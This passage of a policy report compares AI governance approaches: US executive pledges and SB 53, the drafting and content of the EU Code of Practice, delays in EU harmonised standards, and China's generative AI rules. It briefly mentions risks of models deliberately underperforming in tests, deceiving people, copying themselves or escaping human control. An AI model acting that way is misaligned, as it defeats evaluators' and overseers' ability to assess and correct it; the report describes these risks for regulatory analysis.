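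The department then moved to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that can bar a company from defence work. The administration has been defending the designation in federal court. The Center for American Progress notes that OpenAI signed a contract for classified systems a day after the government acted against Anthropic. By May the department had agreements with eight leading AI companies for its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

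A company can insist on a use limit in a contract until the customer can find another supplier that accepts its terms. The department may well have good reasons to resist a supplier's veto over military decisions, since elected governments, not companies, answer for them. But procurement is an unreliable source of stricter rules, and a contract between an agency and a developer doesn't limit how anyone else uses the model.

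The most direct way to make a pledge enforceable is a statute that requires a company to follow its published policy, as California's SB 53 does. The accord is not a safety framework under that law, but if a signatory committed in its framework to a yearly outside audit of its controls and then skipped it, the state's Attorney General could sue. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so a company that falsely claimed to have had an audit could be liable.

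A company can avoid the first of these risks by leaving the promise out, but state law is currently the clearest way to make a promise to the president enforceable. A federal law that overrode the state statutes without imposing a similar duty would remove this means of enforcement.

### Speed, reversal and the record of earlier pledges

The accord's first deadlines fall 93 days after its signing. SB 53 gave developers almost exactly as much notice, so the accord saved time by not having to pass a legislature. The export directive was faster than both because Commerce could act alone and gave Anthropic no time to prepare.

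An executive can also undo its own measures quickly. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order, which had asked developers to perform safety evaluations and was less than fifteen months old. The order's compute threshold survives mainly because state legislators copied it into their statutes. Trump's own policy changed even faster. His administration disclaimed any licensing on 2 June, then imposed a licence requirement on one company on 12 June. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that without an orderly process the White House would improvise under pressure and probably overreach.

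Quick reversal is useful when the original decision was wrong. If the directive against Anthropic was a mistake, the government corrected it in eighteen days, whereas amending a statute would probably take Congress more than eighteen months. But companies and their customers will struggle to plan if an official can impose and remove restrictions by letter. After receiving the directive, Anthropic argued that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

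A pledge's value also depends on whether companies keep it, and the record is mixed. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues used a rubric to score the sixteen companies that had signed the 2023 pledges, based on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over 50%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero.

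Those scores measure disclosure, so they probably understate what companies did. A developer may guard its weights well but say little about how, to avoid helping thieves. The Seoul pledge is easier to check because signatories promised to publish a framework. By METR's count, at least eight of the twenty had not published one ten months after the deadline.

Companies seem to keep a pledge more reliably when outsiders can see whether they have kept it and the government can respond if they break it. The accord only partly meets the first condition. By February 2027 the public should know whether all six companies have hired an auditor, but it may be unable to tell whether any auditor has finished checking a model.

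## How the EU wrote its code of practice with the companies it binds

The White House accord gave six companies deadlines without a statute, whereas the EU passed a statute first. Its AI Act placed duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe. The European Commission then invited those companies and hundreds of other participants to help settle what the duties meant in practice. The resulting Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies must meet the duties it explains.

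### Why the AI Act left the detail to a code

Article 53 requires a provider to document its model, give information to companies that build products on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. There are exemptions for some open-source models. Article 54 requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. Article 55 adds duties on evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity for models with systemic risk.

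These duties are broad even where the wording looks technical. Article 55, which the European Commission reproduced in the first draft of the code, requires providers to evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Evaluators had not agreed on such protocols when the Act passed, so legislators had no settled test to name.

The timing of the negotiations probably mattered too. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that lawmakers introduced the rules for general-purpose models late, as a separate set from the rest of the Act. That left little time to work out detailed requirements.

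Article 56 of the EU AI Act left the detail to codes of practice, which had to be ready by 2 May 2025. If there was no adequate code by 2 August, the Commission could impose common rules. This gave companies a reason to help finish the code, since they would probably have had less influence over the Commission's binding rules.

### From the call for participants to the final text

The AI Office opened the process in July 2024 with a public consultation and a call for participants, who had until 25 August to sign up. The consultation drew almost 430 submissions. Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening plenary on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). The attendees included model providers, companies that build on the models, academics and civil society groups.

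Thirteen independent experts, not the companies, wrote the text. The AI Office appointed them as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, partly because they had no financial interest in the outcome. One group covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered how companies assess systemic risks, mitigate them technically and govern them internally. Besides Yoshua Bengio, the chairs included Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, who led the group on governance.

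Model providers also had their own workshops with the chairs, starting on 23 October 2024. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) explained that providers had separate workshops because the code is mainly addressed to them. The discussions followed Chatham House rules, which let participants repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. The AI Office promised to share high-level minutes with everyone in the plenary. Critics have since argued that the workshops gave companies privileged access.

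The chairs published the first draft on 14 November 2024, the week after they had planned. The working groups discussed it the following week, and the chairs received 354 written comments. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) announced the next version on 19 December, 35 days after the first. Participants had until 15 January to respond, a period that included Christmas, and sent 336 submissions.

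The chairs had planned the third draft for the week of 17 February but published it on 11 March and allowed nineteen days for comments. They wrote in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that they would need more time for consultation and deliberation. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) reported that they also planned extra workshops for civil society groups and for businesses that use the models. Such short comment periods probably favoured large developers, which have full-time policy staff, over the many charities that don't.

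The Commission first expected a final text in April 2025, and then in May. It published the code on 10 July, 69 days after the legal deadline. By the Commission's count, more than 1,400 people had taken part by then, and the chairs had worked through over 1,600 written submissions and feedback from 40 workshops. The delay left companies 23 days to prepare before the duties began to apply, and the AI Office had to promise signatories a lenient first year.

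### What the Safety and Security chapter requires

Two of the code's chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all providers of general-purpose models. The third, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, is only for providers of models with systemic risk. It expands the four duties in Article 55 into ten commitments, which cover a model from its development until well after its release. Its chairs assumed when they wrote it that about five to fifteen companies would be subject to the Article 55 duties.

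A signatory first writes a safety framework. It must approve the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. At least once a year, it must check whether the framework is still adequate and whether staff have followed it.

The company then identifies the risks its model poses. It must always consider four:

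- attacks or accidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

It must also look for other systemic risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and write scenarios showing how each risk it identifies could lead to harm.

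The company analyses a risk by combining tests of the model with other evidence, such as incident databases and forecasts. Its testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people who might misuse it, and must guard against the model deliberately underperforming. The company then estimates how likely and severe the harm is, and a label such as "moderate" is enough.

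The most important commitment is that a company may continue developing, releasing or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. For each of the four named risks, the company defines measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must add a safety margin for flaws in its tests and for later improvements to the model. If it does not judge the risks acceptable, it must strengthen its safeguards and assess the model again, and withhold, restrict or recall the model if necessary.

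This resembles the promise that companies made in Seoul, but with a statutory duty behind it. Each company still sets its own standards, as under California's SB 53, but in Europe it must justify them to the AI Office. The office could in principle conclude that a company's framework does not meet the Act's duty to mitigate systemic risks, even if the company followed that framework perfectly.

Safeguards come in two kinds. Safety mitigations include filtering a model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse dangerous requests and giving access to vetted users first. Security mitigations must protect the model from theft by at least insiders and a criminal group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and €1 million to spend. A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than one anyone can already download.

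The company explains all this in a Model Report, which it must normally give the AI Office by the time the model goes on sale. The report must justify the decision to proceed and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A signatory must publish summaries of its framework and reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The second draft would have had companies publish redacted versions of the documents, not just summaries. Compared with SB 53, the code gives the regulator more information but gives the public a weaker right to read a company's safety policy.

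Deadlines for reporting a serious incident depend on the harm. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. It has fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report.

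The code divides responsibility for risk within a company among four roles. A board committee or similar body oversees risk management, and the executives who run research and products are responsible for the risks their work creates. Another executive, who must not run those businesses, monitors how well they manage those risks. An internal audit function or its equivalent checks the whole system. In October 2026, more than fifteen months after the code came out, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explained how to interpret this commitment and included a detailed checklist.

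### How the drafts changed

The provision on outside evaluation was among the most disputed, and it changed in every version whose wording can be compared. The table shows it alongside three others.

| | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation before release | "Sufficient" testing by independent experts | Only for risks that might exceed those of models already on the market, or that the company lacks the expertise to assess | For each systemic risk, with two exceptions |
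| Near misses | Company reports them to the AI Office | Company is encouraged to report them | Company considers them in its own assessments and includes related patterns in incident reports |
| Report on each model | Same document the company uses for its own decision | Must give the reasoning behind the decision | Must justify why the risks are acceptable |
| Whistleblowers | Reporting channels and protections, with few details | Detailed channels and protections at companies with more than 50 employees | Not retaliating is one example of a healthy risk culture |

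The first draft did not define "sufficient" and asked participants when outside testing would be counterproductive. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the chairs reported that some participants wanted stricter requirements and others wanted outside assessment to be voluntary. Providers argued that there were too few established evaluators, that the work might be unnecessary and onerous, and that the rule could turn into a system of approval before release. The chairs responded by limiting when a company needed an outside assessor and making clear that companies could disagree with an assessor's recommendations.

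Accounts conflict on whether the third draft weakened the requirements for outside assessment. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025), a legal news summary, described the draft as narrowing third-party evaluations. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thought the draft considerably diluted the code's safeguards overall but made it harder for providers to exempt themselves from outside assessment. The institute's reading fits the industry's reaction better. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, technology trade bodies complained of "burdensome" external risk assessments. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a lobbying document in the German parliament's register, urged the chairs to make them optional.

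The final code normally requires outside evaluation. A company can skip it for a given risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on tests of both general ability and the relevant dangerous ability, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The company must also know the earlier model well, which usually means having built it or being able to download it. The second draft had allowed comparisons with any similar model on the EU market.

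The other exception applies if the company can't find a qualified evaluator. It must have started looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Suppose a developer builds a large model that clearly outperforms everything it has made before, and then a smaller, cheaper version. The developer can't use the first exception for the large model on any of the four named risks, because the model's general scores are too high. It has to find outside evaluators and give them enough time, which the code suggests should be at least 20 business days in most cases. The evaluators may also need access to a version with few safeguards. The developer can probably sell the smaller model without outside evaluation. The code therefore directs outside scrutiny to the models most likely to be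 dangerous.

The exception for companies that can't find an evaluator is the weaker part of the rule. METR and similar organisations already struggle to test every important model, so a developer may truthfully report that nobody was available. The European think tank interface wanted the AI Office to accredit evaluators and governments to help fund them. The second draft mentioned a list of assessors recognised by the AI Office, but the final chapter leaves the choice of evaluator to the company, which must explain it in the Model Report. Outside evaluators also have no power to stop a release.

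Companies got some of what they wanted in other parts of the code. The lobbying document asked the chairs to drop near-miss reporting, and the final code has no separate duty to report near misses. It also objected to fixed qualifications for in-house testers, such as a doctorate, and the final code calls its list of qualifications "indicative". But the chairs rejected its request to take harmful manipulation off the list of risks that every signatory must assess. It is unclear from these outcomes alone whether the document influenced them.

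Whistleblower protection lost the most detail. EU whistleblowing law still applies regardless of the code, but the chairs thought it left gaps. In a statement accompanying the final chapter, they urged the AI Office to create its own channel for confidential reports.

### What a company gains by signing

The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. The Commission says that for companies that sign, it will focus its enforcement on whether they follow the code. A company that signs only one chapter gets this benefit only for the duties that chapter covers. Companies can withdraw at any time, and must decide whether to sign again if the AI Office updates the text.

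A company that declines to sign the code must report its own measures to the AI Office. The Commission expects it to explain why they are adequate, for instance by comparing them with the code's. The company may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how the company works.

The AI Office also promised that for the first year, until August 2026, it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented the whole code as acting in good faith. That leniency has ended. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, whether or not their providers signed.

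The Commission says the code adds no obligations beyond the Act's. Some companies disagree, especially about outside evaluation, and the dispute is over the meaning of Recital 114 in the Act's preamble. According to the lobbying document, the recital lets providers choose between internal and external testing. The chairs interpret it as calling for external testing where appropriate, and saw their task as specifying when that is.

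In principle, a company that prefers its own reading of the rules can decline to sign the code and defend its internal tests to the AI Office. The code will still influence the outcome, because the Commission suggests using it as the point of comparison. Even a company that adopts the code in full is not fully protected, because the preamble to the third draft stated that following it would not be conclusive evidence of compliance.

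The EU AI Act also lets the Commission approve a code through an implementing act and give it "general validity" across the EU. The Commission still describes the code as a voluntary tool.

### Who signed and who refused

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews on 1 August 2025 that some 26 companies were among the first to sign. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 companies that signed the whole code and one that signed a single chapter. The full signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller firms that are unlikely to have a model with systemic risk, so the total is a poor measure of how well the code covers frontier AI.

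The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) uses the code's provisions on outside evaluation to compare eight leading developers. Of these, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the full code, while xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai are not listed as signatories.

xAI supported the safety chapter but called the copyright rules an overreach. It must therefore show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta announced its refusal in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act.

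Kaplan's complaint about scope has some basis, because the Act does not clearly require outside evaluation. His complaint about uncertainty is harder to reconcile with Meta's refusal to sign, because a company outside the code has to persuade the AI Office that its own methods are adequate without knowing what the office will accept. Meta may have judged that this was better than commitments it disliked, or that signing would weaken its position in a later dispute over what the Act requires.

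The signatories continue to influence how the code works. They have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help companies apply it consistently. Gardhouse and colleagues worry that giving providers so much discretion could weaken the constraints on AI agents, which act with little human supervision. But they also credit the code with requiring extensive measures against misuse, which gets relatively little attention in the Act itself.

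### Which harms count in Europe and the United States

The European code and the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois cover the same core dangers but define them differently. The state laws share a definition of catastrophic risk that sets a minimum number of casualties or amount of damage, while the European code has no numerical threshold. Under the code, a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale.

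| Harm | EU Code of Practice | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Every signatory must assess it | Covered above the damage threshold |
| Cyberattacks | Every signatory must assess large-scale attacks | Covered above the threshold if the model acts without meaningful human oversight |
| Loss of control | Every signatory must assess it | Covered above the threshold |
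| Large-scale manipulation | Every signatory must assess it | Not covered |
| Threats to fundamental rights | Signatories must consider whether the model poses a systemic risk | Not covered |

The European and state rules differ on cyberattacks. If a criminal gang directed each step of an attack on a hospital network, using a model as an expert assistant, the attack would be relevant to a European risk assessment. It would probably fall outside the state definition, because people were in charge throughout.

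Manipulation is the clearest addition. Before release, a signatory has to test whether its model could, for example, help someone target millions of voters with personalised deception, and decide whether that risk is acceptable. The lobbying document argued that such harm depends mostly on how a company builds a product around the model, so testing the model alone can't measure it well. That is a reasonable point about measurement, but how persuasive a model is depends partly on the model itself, and its developer is best placed to test that before other companies build products on it.

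The EU also collects reports on smaller harms. If advice from a signatory's chatbot contributed to one user's death, the company would have ten days to tell the AI Office. The state laws would generally require a report only if the death involved a loss of control, a stolen model or one of the catastrophic risks. New York and Illinois often set shorter deadlines than the EU for the incidents they cover.

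The code protects fundamental rights less strongly than the table may suggest. The first draft named large-scale discrimination as one of six systemic risks that every signatory would have had to address. By the third draft, addressing risks to fundamental rights was optional. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the chairs had excluded risks that the Act itself recognises, such as harmful bias and threats to privacy.

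The final code partly addresses this criticism. When signatories look for further risks, they must draw on a list of examples that includes discrimination, privacy and the environment. But a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities. Older and weaker models are also biased, so a provider could fairly easily conclude that bias in its new model is not a systemic risk.

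This narrow approach follows the Act's definition of systemic risk, which contains the same condition. The Act deals with much everyday discrimination in its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. But Gardhouse and colleagues note that the EU has postponed those rules until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

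## Why technical standards for the AI Act came late

The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems largely because the technical standards meant to explain them were not ready. These rules depend on what people use AI for, so a company that sells software for screening job applicants must follow them whether it builds on a frontier model or a much smaller one. The EU did not postpone the separate duties of frontier model developers, which the Code of Practice explains.

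### From the Commission's request to legal effect

Since 1985, EU product laws have generally stated only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to harmonised standards. For the AI Act, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are Europe's national standards bodies, to write the standards. They had set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. So far one of its standards, EN 18286, has gone through the whole procedure. It covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises, documents and checks its own work on a system.

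1. The Commission sends a request listing the legal requirements that the standards must cover. It sent the AI request on 22 May 2023, before the Act had passed, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, and revised it in 2025.
2. Experts on the committee write a draft. Seven Commission officials follow JTC 21 as observers, but they do not vote or write the text.
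3. National standards bodies hold an enquiry, in which they publish the draft, collect comments and vote. For EN 18286 this took twelve weeks, from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. Seventeen partner organisations, including trade unions and equality bodies, could also comment.
4. The national bodies hold a formal vote on the revised text. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry, shows that this vote closed on 11 June 2026. CEN and CENELEC published the standard in July.
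5. The Commission assesses whether the standard satisfies the request and the law.
6. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. It did so for EN 18286 on 14 October 2026, Digital Policy Alert records.

Only the last step creates the presumption of conformity. A recruitment software company that follows EN 18286 is now presumed to meet the Act's quality management duty, but it still has to prove by other means that it manages risks and keeps proper logs. The European Parliament or a member state can object to a standard after citation, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

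The procedure took 1,241 days, and 892 of them had passed before the enquiry opened. Most of the delay therefore came while the committee was writing the draft, before the national bodies could vote on it.

### The missed deadline and the measures of October 2025

Smith writes that the standards were due by August 2025, a year before the first high-risk duties were to apply. In February 2025, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed every draft. They found problems with how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together and what each one covered. By April, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 8* (2025), published by the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) for people following JTC 21, was telling readers to expect delays.

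In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains that a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The committee's working groups would then give final comments on each draft before the enquiry. If the national bodies approved a draft at the enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote and leave any comments for the next version. They hoped to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

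The drafting group addressed the slowest stage. Skipping the vote saves less time, and it carries more risk because a flaw that a national body points out during the enquiry could remain in the published standard. If the Commission then cited that standard, companies could rely on the flawed version until it was replaced. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members warned the measures could undermine consensus.

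The measures have not produced a full set of standards. The table shows the status of four standards in early December 2026, though its forecasts date from June. "prEN" marks a draft. The sources are iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* (2026), a second catalogue entry for iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) and, for the German comment period, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

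| Standard | Subject | Position |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | In the Official Journal since 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Enquiry began on 7 May 2026; German comment period ended on 11 November; publication forecast for 30 March 2027 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Enquiry began on 7 May 2026; publication forecast for 12 January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging and record-keeping | Enquiry began on 28 May 2026 |

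On those forecasts, the risk management and cybersecurity standards will both miss the end-of-2026 target. The Commission will also need to assess them, and EN 18286 was cited about three months after its adoption.

### How the delay changed the AI Act

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk duties. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026. Their amending law took effect on 27 July, six days before the first of those duties would have applied.

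Hogan Lovells' *EU legislators agree to delay for high-risk AI rules* (2026) reports that the duties for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI built into regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to the late standards and to member states' delay in setting up the authorities that would supervise the rules. Hogan Lovells adds that the EU was under considerable geopolitical pressure to reduce the burden on technology companies. Finishing the standards on time would have removed the best argument for a postponement, though some governments might have wanted one anyway.

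The postponement also exempts more systems. If a provider lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the new date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years under the old rules. AI companies update their products often, so many products will lose the exemption, but companies now have sixteen more months to qualify for it.

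The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* describes the new dates as a fixed timeline. Fixed dates give companies certainty, but the duties will begin in December 2027 even if the remaining standards are not ready, unless legislators amend the Act again.

The rules for frontier models kept their original timetable and became enforceable in August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported. They did not depend on JTC 21, because the Commission asked the committee only for standards on high-risk systems. Completing those standards would still leave frontier developers without a harmonised standard to follow.

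The EU got detailed rules sooner where it did not use a standards committee. Appointed experts could settle the text of the Code of Practice after hearing objections, while JTC 21 needs its members and then the national bodies to agree. But the code is legally weaker because it gives no presumption of conformity. The 2026 amendment also removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity by implementing act.

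### Why the committee was slow

Harmonised standards are often late for reasons unrelated to AI. Smith points out that the revision of a European cement standard has been under way for more than a decade. Makers of radio equipment had no harmonised standard for some of their cybersecurity duties until 2025, and nearly all of them had to plan for expensive outside assessments. In October, Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomed a Commission proposal to replace the law that governs the whole standard-setting procedure.

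Smith calls JTC 21 one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory, which makes agreement slower. The experts who write the drafts are volunteers, usually with other jobs, and someone other than CEN and CENELEC has to pay for the months they spend in meetings.

This favours organisations with money. The European Trade Union Confederation has the equivalent of 3.6 full-time staff for all its standards work, which includes machinery and protective equipment as well as AI, according to a CEN-CENELEC seminar presentation (2026). EU grants help fund this kind of work. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that its grants averaged €366,000 a year for the confederation and €1.37 million for the consumer group ANEC, again for all their standards work. ANEC has experts in every JTC 21 working group, but the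 main environmental coalition seems only to follow the discussions.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, says that large technology companies are overrepresented in JTC 21. The Commission cites a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Outsiders cannot easily check either account, because the committee does not publish its members' affiliations. An "independent" could be a consultant with corporate clients, and Corporate Europe Observatory wants consultants to name their clients. A count of members also shows little about who has time to write the standards.

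The committee could also borrow less existing work than it might have hoped. ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, had already published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. The Commission decided that it was unsuitable for the Act's quality management duty because it rests on a different understanding of risk. StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management* describes JTC 21's own risk management draft as covering risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. The draft says that it is not meant for managing risks "faced by organizations".

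Fundamental rights are especially hard to write into a product standard. A standard for climbing ropes can set a minimum breaking load that any competent laboratory can test. A comparable rule for recruitment software might limit the difference between the rejection rates of equally qualified men and women. Engineers can measure that difference, but they have no technical way to decide how large a difference to allow.

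The Commission designed its checklist for assessing standards with products in mind. Under the checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. This focus on products fits poorly with an Act that requires providers to have a quality management system, and the one finished standard is about how a company runs itself.

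### Who should decide which risks are acceptable

Critics of the procedure object that private committees should not settle ethical questions. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, workers and civil society, raises this objection about employment. Its *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market* insists that standards must remain technical tools and must not regulate workers' rights or working conditions. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman mainly about secrecy. It argued that the public should be able to read the minutes and know who drafts rules that have legal effect and bear on fundamental rights.

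The Commission replied that turning legal requirements into specifications takes technical specialists and industry expertise. It thinks private companies' active participation is reasonable because they are also the main users of the standards. Legislators do lack this expertise. Few could say which events a biometric system should log, and a statute that listed them would soon need amending.

The EU's Court of Justice has held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and it ruled in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in access to them. The Commission argued that this ruling applies only after a standard is cited, when it gains legal effect, and so does not cover drafts, agendas or minutes. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, observed in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that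 the court had not taken a position on those documents. The Commission's argument may be legally correct, but the committee has already made the important choices by the time a standard is cited.

Anjinho closed the case on 25 November. In the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission meaningfully reviews the content of standards before approving them. But she encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open. The Code of Practice shows that this is practical, since its chairs were publicly known and anyone could read the drafts.

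The risk management draft leaves the hardest choice to providers. It requires them to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", according to DIN's *AI Risk Management*. JTC 21 has therefore not imposed its own view of how much discrimination is tolerable. Instead, the company selling the product decides, although it has a financial interest in the answer and is even less accountable to the public than the committee.

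It would be better if a technical committee decided how to measure harms and legislators, or the Commission under powers they grant, set limits for the most serious harms. The Act already allows the Commission to write "common specifications" if the standards are deficient. In February 2026 the Commission said it was not planning any, though it would reconsider if it found the finished standards inadequate.

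### International and American standards for testing

JTC 21 adopts ISO and IEC standards where they suit European law and writes its own where they do not, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence*. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that includes CAISI, does much of the work. NIST publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework and has started an initiative on standards for AI agents. American companies use this work to guide their practice, but following it brings no presumption of conformity with a federal frontier law, because no such law exists. NIST can also revise its voluntary guidance without waiting for dozens of national bodies to vote.

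Neither approach has yet produced an agreed test for frontier models. White's *The interplay between AI standards, regulations* quotes the OECD economist Luis Aranda, who said that standards describe what good looks like but "don't tell you how to measure good". Measurement is the harder problem for frontier models, whose evaluators are still changing their methods. If a test took as long as EN 18286 to pass through the European procedure, it would gain legal effect almost three and a half years after the Commission requested it.

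## How China, South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom have made their rules

China's first binding rules on generative AI took effect 126 days after publication of the draft, about a tenth of the time EN 18286 took. Chinese agencies applied the rules before settling the technical details. South Korea passed a broad statute and left the details to a decree. Japan passed a law without penalties and is now planning to add some. The United Kingdom set up an institute to test frontier models but still has no law requiring developers to cooperate with it.

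### China regulates by agency and leaves the statute for later

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, published draft measures on generative AI on 11 April 2023 and accepted comments for a month. Seven agencies issued the final version in July, and it took effect on 15 August. They did not need a legislative vote because existing laws on cybersecurity and data gave them the authority. The final text was milder than the draft. For example, it dropped a three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced prohibited content.

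The measures require a security assessment and a filing from any provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most public chatbots. The provider tests its own model and submits the results to the regulator's provincial office. Officials there run their own checks before the national regulator decides. A company that skips this process cannot lawfully open the service to the public, so the filing works much like a licence. By the end of 2024 the regulator had accepted filings for 302 services.

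Companies had to comply for more than six months before they had a detailed description of a good assessment. The national cybersecurity standards committee, whose members include technology companies, published one in February 2024. Under this document, providers should keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. A model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The document is formally technical guidance, but a provider that ignores it is unlikely to get through the filing.

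Most of the 31 risks concern what a model says. They include subversion, discrimination, breaches of commercial secrets and violations of privacy. The guidance also tells providers to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or help someone make biological weapons, but sets no test for any of these. A model could therefore pass every numerical requirement without anyone checking whether it can break into a power company's network. The measures also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China, so they don't cover a dangerous model that only the developer's staff use.

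China's later plans go further. On 3 November 2026 an official of the national planning agency said the country would speed up comprehensive AI legislation, according to *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), a report from the Chinese business news site 财新网. The agency also plans safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a digest of press reports, reports that they have been described as among the most comprehensive efforts to keep AI from escaping human control. The digest gives no timetable, and it is not yet clear whether the standards will contain tests for that danger or only mention it.

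Companies will probably help to write China's AI rules. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) reports that the country's market regulator worked with leading companies and research institutes on 29 general standards, on subjects such as data governance and security. These international standards are not binding by themselves. The regulator has also worked with other countries on a guideline for generative AI, which gives deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models as examples of risks, but not catastrophes.

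China has also been fast only with agency rules. The State Council, China's cabinet, put an AI law on its legislative agenda in 2023, but Caixin reports that the country still has no national AI statute. Even agency rules can take longer than four months. The requirement to label AI-generated content took 352 days from its draft in September 2024 to its entry into force in September 2025, about as long as California's SB 53 took from introduction to effect.

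### South Korea passed the statute first

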